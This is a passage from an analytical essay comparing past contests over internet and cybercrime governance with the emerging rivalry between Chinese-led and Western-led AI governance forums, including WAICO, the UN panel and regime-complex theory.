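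Opponents of cyber sovereignty accept that states may regulate the internet, as the EU does more than most, but they object to state authority without outside limits. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, describes cyber sovereignty as a model in which human rights law does not effectively restrain governments. For example, a ministry that blocks news sites can dismiss foreign criticism as interference. Opponents also argue that separate national rules for addresses or routing could fragment the internet, because networks rely on shared standards to exchange data.

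China has not applied the principle consistently. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that China had a paragraph removed from a 2025 UN report. The paragraph held states responsible for proxies operating from their territory. A government that claims authority over its part of cyberspace should find it hard to disown attacks that start there. The account is not neutral, since Painter once led American cyber diplomacy, but it is also quite critical of Western governments.

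### The Dubai conference of 2012

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held a conference in Dubai to update its International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone operators in different countries connect their networks and pay each other. Delegates came from 151 countries, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated regulations*. Some governments, including Russia and China, wanted to extend the treaty to the internet. The United States and its allies did not want a body of governments to set rules for the internet.

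Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)* explains that the final text did not mention the internet, but the objectors thought some articles could apply to it. An article on unwanted bulk messages, for example, might give a government an excuse to filter e-mail. Delegates also disagreed about a separate resolution on internet governance, and a vote on countries' access to networks ended any chance of general agreement.

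Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did and 55 did not, according to IP-Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). China, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam signed. The United States, the EU countries and Japan refused, and so did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. These camps are not fixed, since Kenya later became a founding member of WAICO.

The practical effect was small. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* observed that the conference had created two regulatory frameworks, because countries that refused the new treaty could keep the 1988 one. But CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012) pointed out that those countries still accounted for most internet traffic. People in France could still reach websites in Indonesia, because the connection did not depend on either treaty.

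An ITU expert group finished its work in January 2026 without agreeing on whether to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. It listed three options, according to RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026): suspend the discussion, reconvene the group, or call another conference like the one in Dubai. EU governments opposed a new conference, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha in November and set priorities for networks, access and AI standards, but its closing announcement left questions about the ITU's role in internet governance unresolved, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

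### Two UN groups on how states behave in cyberspace

Russia put the security of information technology on the UN's agenda in 1998 and has wanted a treaty ever since. The UN instead set up a series of small expert groups. Meyer (2026) traces their history in *Global Cyber Security*. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not attack critical infrastructure that serves another country's public, or let others use their territory for malicious cyber activity. The next group broke up in 2017 without a report.

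In November 2018 the United States and Russia proposed different successors. The United States wanted another group of experts, which would have had fifteen to twenty-five members if it followed earlier practice. Russia wanted a working group open to every UN member. A General Assembly committee approved both, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups*.

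| Proposal | Sponsor | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group open to all members | Russia | 109 | 45 | 16 |
| New expert group | United States | 139 | 11 | 18 |

China voted against the American proposal, and its representative asked whether countries that had opposed the Russian one would get "tickets" to the working group. Many governments supported both proposals. About 170 delegations took part in each vote, so if they were the same ones, at least 78 voted for both. Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines were among them, and Indonesia's representative said the two groups could complement each other.

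In *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms*, Grigsby expected only countries with large missions in New York to follow both groups properly. He also thought the split would encourage forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the answer it wants. The workload was a problem, but the groups did not produce rival rules. Both agreed on final reports in 2021, and the open group reaffirmed the eleven norms the experts had written.

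Governments then argued about what should come next. *Building Cyber Peace While Preparing for Cyber War* recounts that France and Egypt, with 38 other countries and the EU, had proposed a programme of action in October 2020. Meyer's *Cyber Security at the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2022) reports that a divisive tone returned to the committee in 2022, reminding many observers of 2018. When France and Russia proposed competing designs for a permanent body, most governments again supported both, though the texts contradicted each other in places.

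Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean diplomat, chaired the second open working group, which met for eleven week-long sessions over four years. He had governments agree on a progress report each year, and each report built on the previous one. On 11 July 2025 they agreed by consensus to set up a "single-track" permanent forum, now called the Global Mechanism. It held its first full session in New York in July 2026. Moving from two rival groups to one body had taken nearly seven years.

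Russia got the format it had asked for in 2018, a body open to every state. Western governments kept most of their position on substance, because the Mechanism starts from the voluntary norms and has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. NAMIB's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation still pressed for legally binding agreements at the first session after the merger. Because the Mechanism decides by consensus, each side can block the other indefinitely.

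The merger was bad for companies and civil society. Canada and Chile, with the support of 42 states, had proposed that governments give written, public reasons for excluding an organisation and hold a majority vote if they could not agree, but the proposal failed. In the first round of applications, governments blocked 50 of 92 organisations, and a single objection without a reason was enough to block one, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so the diplomats lost advice from people who do this work.

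### The Budapest and Hanoi conventions

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first international treaty on cybercrime. It obliges its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. More than eighty countries now belong, including non-European ones such as the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia helped negotiate the convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russian officials believed one article infringed their country's sovereignty, but a former Council of Europe official says they misread it.

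Russia then campaigned for a UN treaty, arguing that the Budapest Convention was too European to become universal. In November 2018 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on cybercrime by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions, in what looked like a contest between two blocs. Every country that the American think tank New America had classified as favouring an open internet voted no, according to its *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018). A year later the General Assembly agreed to start negotiations, again over Western objections.

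Western governments decided to take part in negotiating the UN cybercrime convention and shaped much of the result. Russia's draft covered "extremist" and subversive activity as well as ordinary cybercrime, but the final text largely follows the Budapest Convention, as Pavlova and her co-authors note. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024, and 71 states and the EU signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. By then, the blocs of 2018 had largely broken up. China and Russia were among the first to sign, as were Britain, Australia and thirteen EU countries, and 32 of the signatories already belonged to the Budapest Convention, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

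Competition also helped the older treaty, the Budapest Convention. Many more countries joined it after the UN talks began, because joining no longer looked like opposing a UN treaty.

Critics of the Hanoi Convention worry most about its broad surveillance powers. Governments can ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, even one unrelated to hacking. A country where insulting the president carries a five-year sentence could ask another country for a critic's e-mails. The other country may refuse a request that discriminates on grounds of political opinion, but it doesn't have to. About a dozen human rights groups urged governments not to sign the convention.

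Ninety-six countries have signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three have ratified it, and it needs forty ratifications to take effect, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed, and most of the electronic evidence that investigators need is there or in a handful of its partners. A detective in Colombia who wants the records of an American e-mail provider will therefore still depend on the Budapest Convention or a bilateral agreement. Pavlova and her co-authors think this could make Budapest the only practical option for many countries, even those that prefer the UN treaty politically.

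### Wuzhen and the Internet Governance Forum

The UN created the Internet Governance Forum in 2006 as a yearly meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss the internet on equal terms. It cannot make rules. China started a yearly World Internet Conference in the town of Wuzhen in 2014. On the last night of the first conference, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors and asked for comments by morning. The draft endorsed internet sovereignty. Some guests objected, and the organisers dropped the declaration.

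In 2022 China turned the conference into an international organisation, without using a treaty among states as WAICO did. Companies, institutions and individual experts can be members, so on paper it is more open than WAICO.

Attendance at the Wuzhen Summit is still good. About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions came in November 2026, and ministerial-level officials from nearly twenty countries discussed "people-centered" AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). The programme included 27 smaller forums on subjects such as robotics and how AI agents can work together, according to 中国网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026).

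It is hard to name a rule that network operators outside China follow because of Wuzhen. The same is true of the Internet Governance Forum, which was never tasked with writing rules. Wuzhen did not replace that forum or draw governments away from it, and the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025. Wuzhen did give China a place to meet foreign companies and ministers, and a yearly audience for its slogan of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", which China has since used in UN documents.

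### How the wording reached AI

On 22 July 2026, six days after the WAICO signing, China published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which it had submitted to the Global Mechanism. The paper's central term is "digital sovereignty". In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presents this as the next step after cyber sovereignty. Much of the paper is about AI, and its language closely resembles that of China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

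| Subject | AI Initiative, October 2023 | Cyber paper, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of states | "National sovereignty" | "Digital sovereignty", including the choice of AI |
| Clubs | Against "exclusive groups" | Against "small-circle governance" |
| Dominant suppliers | Against "technological monopolies" | Against "technological monopoly" |
| Testing | A system based on levels of risk | Global standards for assessing the risk of large AI models |

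Chinese diplomats evidently move language between internet policy and AI policy in both directions. They demanded sovereignty in internet policy years before they applied the demand to AI, but the proposal to grade the risk of AI models appeared in the AI text first. The 2026 paper calls for "multilateral, democratic, and transparent" internet governance, three adjectives that governments had already agreed on at a UN summit in 2003. Those governments also called for the full involvement of companies and civil society, while China now wants all stakeholders to participate under the "leading role of the government".

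In arguments over the internet, China mostly used the term "sovereignty" to defend a state's right to keep foreign content out, but the 2026 paper also uses it to defend a right to bring foreign technology in. The paper says countries should be free to choose their AI "technologies, products, and services", and nobody should force them to take sides. A government under American pressure not to buy Chinese models or equipment could quote that passage. Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) cites the law professor Zhang Xin, who thinks the paper would help developing countries move from receiving rules to writing them. The paper endorses equal treatment, but it proposes no voting rule or other procedure that would let these countries write rules.

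The clearest application to frontier AI came in May, in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (Wang, 2026). Wang, the Chinese foreign ministry's cyber coordinator, complained that an American company had released a model with exceptional hacking abilities and let only a small group of companies and institutions test it. He was almost certainly referring to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He said this replaced national rules with "corporate rules" and global governance with "small-circle governance." He has a reasonable point, because hospitals in countries outside the group were exposed to the same flaws but did not get the same early help. However, sharing such a model with every government would also give it to those that want to attack hospitals.

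Governments may soon have to decide whether to put some of this language into law. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed that a possible protocol to the Hanoi Convention make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia has proposed an offence covering the criminal use of AI. The Chinese offence could cover a fraudster who fakes a bank manager's voice, but also a satirist, depending on who decides what is false. The EU wants evidence of a gap in existing law first, and Britain and New Zealand have asked for similar restraint. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

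### Three outcomes and their conditions

| Outcome | Case | Conditions | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger under the UN | The two groups on state conduct | One parent body; norms already agreed; many governments supported both | Whether to have a treaty; access for outsiders |
| Lasting coexistence | Budapest and Hanoi | Similar duties; countries may join both; a mostly Western group holds the evidence | New offences; whether the UN treaty takes effect |
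| Little influence | Wuzhen and, in practice, the Dubai rules | The internet runs without them | The ITU's role |

A similar merger would be harder to arrange for AI. The General Assembly had created both groups, so it could let them expire and set up a single successor. It cannot dissolve WAICO or the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose members would have to agree to merge them or stop funding them.

For rival forums to coexist, governments only have to write duties that a country can meet at the same time. Negotiators in the cybercrime talks did this by copying much of the older treaty. The WAICO agreement seems to set no rules on AI itself, so for now a country can easily meet its duties alongside those from other forums. A Chinese-backed standard that conflicted with the EU's would be harder to reconcile.

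A forum can have many members and still have little influence. The Dubai text had 89 signatures and a UN agency behind it, but its influence was limited because the countries that refused it had most of the internet's traffic and a workable alternative. If the internet had needed a new treaty to keep running, those countries would have had a reason to bargain.

None of the four contests forced countries to leave one forum to join the other. Governments still made the internet more divided through their own laws. China, for example, blocks many foreign websites but uses the same addressing system as everyone else. Overlapping membership in AI forums would therefore be poor evidence that people in different countries will be able to use the same models.

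### How far AI resembles the internet

The internet already worked when governments began to fight over it. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the technical standards, ICANN coordinated the names, and regional registries handed out the addresses. The diplomats' failure in Dubai did little harm because these bodies carried on. AI has no equivalent bodies for frontier safety. The testing institutes come closest, but they mostly depend on companies' cooperation. If governments fail to agree on how to handle a dangerous model, the decision usually falls to the company that built it and perhaps to that company's government.

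Control over AI is also more concentrated than control over the internet. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, and no two governments could have settled its rules between them. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, so an agreement between the United States and China on severe risks could achieve more than a declaration by a hundred other governments. WAICO, which does not include the United States, resembles the Hanoi Convention, whose members need evidence that is mostly in countries outside it.

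The resemblance is weaker for WAICO's work on access and training. Only the United States can make an American e-mail provider hand over its records, but China can supply AI models without American permission, and its companies already do. WAICO could be useful to a health ministry in Togo even if no Western country ever joined. Neither Wuzhen nor the Dubai treaty offered anything comparable. Their record is a fair reason to doubt WAICO's prospects for making rules, but it probably understates WAICO's strength as a channel for technology.

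AI also lacks one of the pressures that kept countries on a common internet. A country that abandoned the shared internet protocols would lose contact with everyone else, so even governments that distrusted the system stayed in it. But a hospital that uses a Chinese model to read scans can still exchange patients' records with one that uses an American model, if both keep them in a common format. Countries could therefore gradually adopt different suppliers and safety tests without feeling an immediate loss. However, changing a model is often easier than rebuilding a network, so a country's choice of supplier need not be permanent.

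The timescale is the least encouraging part of the comparison. Twenty-seven years passed between Russia's first proposal on cybersecurity and the agreement on a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, and its central norms are still voluntary. Diplomats could wait for some of that time because the basic technology changed slowly. The Global Mechanism's first review conference is due around 2031, when governments will be dealing with very different AI models from those they discussed in 2026.

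## Convergence, competition or two rival systems

The cyber forums overlapped for years, and none had authority over the others. Political scientists call such a set of institutions governing one subject a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 article on the rules for seeds and other plant genetic resources. For example, a company that breeds a new wheat from an Ethiopian variety may own the result under trade law, while a biodiversity treaty recognises Ethiopia's authority over its plants, and a treaty on food crops treats wheat as something its parties share. No institution decides which of these rules takes priority.

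In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that governments would end up with several overlapping institutions rather than one, and so far they have.

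Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025) carried out the first systematic study of this regime complex, coding more than a hundred AI institutions. Guey and colleagues summarise the findings as no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. Geith's earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, maps the institutions from 2015 to 2024 by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

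The weak division of labour matters most for relations between the Chinese-led and Western-led forums. When many bodies issue general principles, they compete for the same ministers' time and signatures, whereas they would have little to compete over if one tested models and another trained officials. Geith and his co-authors' data end before China founded WAICO, which partly fills a gap by giving priority to training and access.

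### Contested multilateralism

A regime complex can grow without conflict, because different ministries start different projects. *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes a more hostile process, in which dissatisfied governments or other groups use one international institution to challenge the rules or practices of another. It takes two forms. In regime shifting, they move an issue to another existing body, as developing countries did when they took their complaints about patents on medicines from the World Trade Organization to the World Health Organization. In competitive regime creation, they found a new body. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the existing energy agency focused too much on fossil fuels.

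Morse and Keohane set three conditions:

1. An institution already exists for the subject, with a mission and established rules or practices.
2. A dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity to a different institution, old or new.
3. The rules or practices of that institution conflict with the existing ones or change them significantly.

WAICO meets the first condition, though the existing institutions are weak. When China proposed WAICO in 2025, the OECD already had its principles and the G7 had its code for developers, but neither was binding. Most of WAICO's founders had never helped write such texts or endorsed them.

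The second condition holds clearly for China, which had complained about "exclusive groups" since 2023. It holds less clearly for the others, since Oman wanted technology and training and Brazil kept its place in GPAI. These governments have added a forum to the ones they already use, which is a weaker step than shifting their activity away from the old ones. China hasn't abandoned other forums either. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months before founding WAICO.

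WAICO doesn't yet meet the third condition, at least on rules for AI. Its agreement lets in any state and puts development first, which differs from the practice of the older clubs. But a government can follow the OECD Principles and belong to WAICO without contradicting itself. WAICO could meet the condition later if its members use its power to harmonise technical standards, which RCC lists as one of its three main functions, to write standards that conflict with those of the EU.

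Guey and colleagues say WAICO is best understood as competitive regime creation. That was a reasonable forecast in June 2026, but the label is premature under Morse and Keohane's conditions for it.

The United States has also practised contested multilateralism. Its officials objected to the UN's work on AI, then took the question of regulation to the G20, which the United States chaired, and got ministers to advise against new regulatory bodies. This was regime shifting aimed at the UN rather than China, so the theory gives no reason to treat China as the only dissatisfied power.

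### Fifteen institutions on one map

Guey and colleagues also provide the best-known numbers for the claim that two systems are forming. They read the founding text of each of their fifteen cases and rated how much it emphasised certain principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the ratings:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result ranges from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with sovereignty, development and openness. A separate scale, from 0 to 5, measures how formalized an institution is, with one point each for a published charter, a permanent secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

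| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Emphasis on development (0 to 2) | Formalization (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
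| ASEAN guide | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The eight Western-led cases are the only ones with negative scores for orientation. Only WAICO and China's own 2023 Initiative combine open membership with a score above +1. The team concludes that AI governance no longer has a single centre and that a "second pole" is forming around sovereignty and development, with WAICO as its first permanent organisation.

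The formula partly produces this division. It subtracts safety from development as if a government had to choose between them, although the Initiative calls for both. A text that gives both equal weight scores zero, as does one that mentions neither. The UN bodies score zero because they balance a strong emphasis on development with a grounding in human rights. The formula also has three principles on the positive side and only two on the negative side.

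Subtracting rights is easier to defend, because the Chinese-led texts do leave out human rights. An index that compared only rights and sovereignty would probably still separate the two groups, but it would show a disagreement about the individual and the state rather than one between safe AI and development.

The paper considers the objection that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already combines universal membership with work for poorer countries. It responds that the ITU is a technical UN agency with no general mandate to govern AI. That is a fair distinction, but it limits the finding to forums that have such a mandate.

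The researchers acknowledge other limits. They scored WAICO from official announcements but several neighbouring cases from finished legal texts. Two people could score the same document differently, and the team had not yet tested how often this happens. The team chose the two axes in advance instead of deriving them from the data, and its fifteen cases are a small share of the hundred or more that exist. The cases also differ widely in kind, including a law, two summits and a regional strategy.

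The paper's reading of WAICO is milder than the phrase "second pole" suggests. It considers WAICO as a competitor to the Western clubs, as a complement to the UN and as a place where developing countries coordinate their positions. It finds that the third description fits the evidence best, and calls WAICO "a caucus with an address". A caucus prepares positions for a larger assembly, so this reading assumes that WAICO's members still want to win votes in a system they share with other countries.

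### WAICO's scores after the signing

The July 2026 agreement makes it possible to score WAICO as an actual organisation. Its formalization score was 1 out of 5 in June and should now be at least 3, because it has a charter, voting rules and a list of members. Points for a secretariat and a budget are harder to justify, because WAICO has no known staff and only a scale for dividing costs whose total is unknown.

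WAICO scores 3, the same as the UN's panel and dialogue and the Hiroshima Process, which has no staff of its own. That score is generous, because the agreement is almost certainly not in force. Russia's government has decided to accept the agreement and has told its foreign ministry to notify China, Sputnik reported, citing a document the government published on 18 November. Russia and China, which has ratified the agreement, are the only two of the 38 founders known to have approved it.

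The orientation score can stay at +2. Xinhua reported in July that WAICO would concentrate on capacity building, practical cooperation including open-source projects, and support for the UN, and that its members would act on the principle of sovereign equality. That justifies full marks for sovereignty, development and openness. The agreement also names a "safe" direction for AI among its aims, which is worth half a point or a full point on the other side. A generous reader could add another half point on that side because the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. The total is therefore between +1.5 and +2.5.

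WAICO has a perfect score for breadth only because the score is based on who may join, not on how many have joined. It has 38 members, about a fifth of the UN's 193. GPAI, which scored 0.5 because its membership is restricted, has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### Three predictions and the actual members

Guey and colleagues made three predictions so that others could check their argument once WAICO took shape. They expected that most of its members would be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, that it would set no political condition for membership, and that few of its members would belong to GPAI.

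The first prediction is correct. None of WAICO's 37 known founders belongs to the OECD, and 28 had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives that the UN's advisers counted. But 118 countries, most of the world's total, had taken part in none of them, so a random draw of 37 UN members would include about 23 of these newcomers. They are therefore only moderately overrepresented among WAICO's founders.

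The second prediction is also correct, according to published accounts of the agreement. It was the safest one, because China had advertised the organisation as open to all and would have gained nothing by adding a membership test. The agreement commits members to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy, but accepting that wording hardly means accepting a political system.

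The third also holds. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are known to belong to both bodies, whereas a random draw would give about nine shared members. But this result largely repeats the first, because an organisation that recruits countries from outside the Western-led forums will necessarily share few members with GPAI.

Low overlap in membership between Chinese-led and Western-led forums may reflect exclusion as well as choice. WAICO excludes nobody, but a partnership based on "shared democratic values" probably would not have admitted some of its members. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the first 29 signatories included Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus.

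All three predictions therefore came true, but they are weak evidence that WAICO is a rival pole, because they would also have come true if it were only a training scheme for countries that had been left out. A better test would be its members' conduct, such as whether they vote together at the UN on questions where they previously disagreed, or adopt a common standard that Western suppliers cannot meet.

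### What each outcome would look like

The two tracks could converge, compete within one system or harden into rival systems. Each outcome should leave different signs.

| Sign | Convergence | Competition within one system | Two rival systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping membership | Grows steadily | Some states join both; sponsors recruit the rest | Shrinks as states leave one side |
| Conflicting rules | Become fewer | Differ in emphasis, but a country can follow both | A country has to choose |
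| Cross-references | Each side cites the other's texts | Both cite the UN and seldom each other | Each side cites only its own |
| Forum shopping | Less reason for it | Frequent | Rare, because states can't move freely |

Too few governments belong to both WAICO and GPAI to indicate convergence. But no government appears to have left a Western-led forum to join WAICO, so membership doesn't fit the prediction of two rival systems either. The figures also cover less than five months, so they can't show a trend.

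No rule in either track clearly forbids something the other requires. They would conflict if, for example, WAICO required suppliers of AI tutors to give school authorities full records of pupils' conversations and the EU's privacy law forbade it. Even then, a Kenyan company could sell a separate version in each market. The systems would become rivals for that company only if maintaining two versions cost so much that it had to give up one market.

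Raustiala and Victor observed that governments sometimes deliberately write a rule that conflicts with an older one to force a change in it. China could try this through WAICO, or it could have WAICO adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization, where Chinese and Western experts already write AI standards together. RCC lists "interoperability" among WAICO's functions, which is consistent with either approach until members decide which systems theirs should work with.

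The documents each side cites suggest that the two sides are competing within one system. According to Xinhua's account of the agreement and WAICO's plans, the organisation promises to support the UN Charter, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. It also promises talks on cooperation with the UN and other international bodies, but Xinhua doesn't name the OECD or the G7. Texts from Western-led forums also cite the UN but seldom mention Chinese texts. One exception is the Paris statement, which listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an occasion for follow-up.

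Forum shopping is common, and the two largest powers do it most. China raised capacity building at the UN and in BRICS, then founded an organisation for it. The United States has opposed the UN's role, and it discusses regulation in the G20 and dangerous incidents directly with Beijing.

Smaller states use the choice of forums in subtler ways. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" and finds three strategies: putting off choosing a side, aligning with one side on selected questions, and acting as go-betweens who put one side's norms into terms the other can accept. According to the paper, these states have this opportunity because nobody can fully explain how advanced models reach their answers. Regulators therefore rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure, which a state can offer to recognise or design for several camps at once.

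This is plausible, and it could bring the two tracks closer. A Singaporean test certificate that both China and the EU accepted would do more for convergence than another declaration. But the three countries are mediating mostly from the Western side, since none is among WAICO's known founders, and South Korea and Singapore belong to the testing network that leaves China out.

The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) objects to describing AI governance as a great-power rivalry. It reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world's economy take a practical approach, in which members pursue shared safety goals through rules that suit local needs. The United States, China and the EU together produce about half of the world's output or more, depending on the measure, so these forums must include at least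 one of them and can't represent an economic majority outside the rivalry. The more useful finding is that members of a regional forum can follow different rules and still cooperate, which competition within one system also requires.

The most serious argument for rival systems is that norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents, as Veronika Blablová suggests in her contribution to CEIAS. A ministry that builds its tax office around a Chinese AI model will probably hire people trained on it, adopt the supplier's safety tests and write its tenders to match. After ten years, the country might have joined a Chinese system without any government deciding to. The same would happen with an American supplier.

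If Blablová is right, counts of members and signatures won't show the split until it is hard to reverse. The evidence for her mechanism is thin so far, since governments such as Tanzania's let start-ups use both countries' technology. Open models also make it easier to leave, because a ministry that holds the weights can hire someone else to run them. She also sees a possible benefit. If WAICO encouraged stricter safety tests for the Chinese models its members use, AI would become safer in countries that no Western-led forum reaches.

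### The evidence for convergence at the United Nations

The best evidence for convergence comes from the UN, where China and the United States have supported each other's proposals. The General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. On 1 July the United States co-sponsored the Chinese-led resolution on capacity building, which recalls the American-led resolution in its opening paragraphs.

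Each resolution also includes a provision that the other sponsor would not have written. The American resolution calls on governments to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese one calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that China can quote against export controls. Both texts cover only non-military AI, and both connect it to development.

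Neither resolution is binding, and co-sponsoring one requires little of a government. But because each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, the two texts are stronger evidence of agreement than separate declarations would be. A Chinese diplomat who objects to human rights language on AI can now expect others to cite the March 2024 resolution.

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue went further, since they are lasting institutions. The panel's forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Their annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They present it at the Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion, and governments don't negotiate a binding text.

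This design suits governments that disagree, because the panel can report how often models help users with a dangerous task while leaving each government to decide how to respond. The first report was due less than five months after the Assembly appointed the experts, which left time to survey existing studies but little time to carry out new ones. The report also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley signatories supported, so the weak division of labour that Geith and his co-authors found extends to the UN.

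The two sides described the new bodies in similar terms when the Assembly created them in August 2025. Xinhua reported that Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for fair access to AI, a full role for developing countries in governing it, and respect for sovereignty. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, praised shared knowledge and common understanding, and said the bodies would build capacity, especially in developing countries. China had promoted capacity building at the UN a year earlier, and the EU now gave it as a main reason for supporting the panel.

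The Group of 77 and European governments want different things from the same bodies, however. The Group of 77 sees the Dialogue as a way to influence rules and gain access to technology, while European governments care more about an independent scientific judgement they can rely on when they regulate. The panel can serve both purposes as long as it avoids questions that divide the two groups, such as whether export controls on chips make the world safer. At least one large government will accuse the experts of acting politically if they take up that question, but developing countries may question the panel's purpose if the experts avoid it.

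American opposition is the main weakness in the case for convergence. In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's texts, but by February 2026 the United States was voting against appointing the experts. China and the EU have come closer at the UN, while the United States has moved away from both. Convergence between the Chinese-led and Western-led tracks would therefore have to accommodate a disagreement within the West.

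WAICO could also weaken the UN bodies it promises to support. Guey and colleagues point out that it could compete with them for the loyalty of developing countries. A small ministry that can send only one official abroad may choose a funded course in Shanghai over a debate in New York. The 2027 Dialogue will be the first real chance to see whether WAICO's members arrive with a common position, and whether that position helps or blocks a compromise.

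Judging by the four signs, the forums are still best described as competing within one system. Their sponsors recruit separately and rarely cite each other, but they use the same UN vocabulary and have left their members free to belong to both sides. The 2024 resolutions show that the two powers can agree on wording when both want to. A treaty or standard that forced governments to choose a side would be much stronger evidence of rival systems than anything that has happened so far.

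### Is a fragmented system worse?

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend studying how institutions are arranged separately from whether the arrangement is good. The classic treatment of the second question is Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which draws on the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies. Its argument predates GPAI and ChatGPT, so the present rivalry can't have shaped it.

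Their first argument for a central institution is that a single body with a clear mandate has the power to get its rules followed, which ten competing forums lack. Taking part would also require fewer resources. Togo's ministry could send its one AI specialist to a single meeting instead of following the UN Dialogue, WAICO's Council and the next summit. A well-designed central body would also discourage forum shopping and keep rules on related subjects, such as safety and trade, from contradicting each other.

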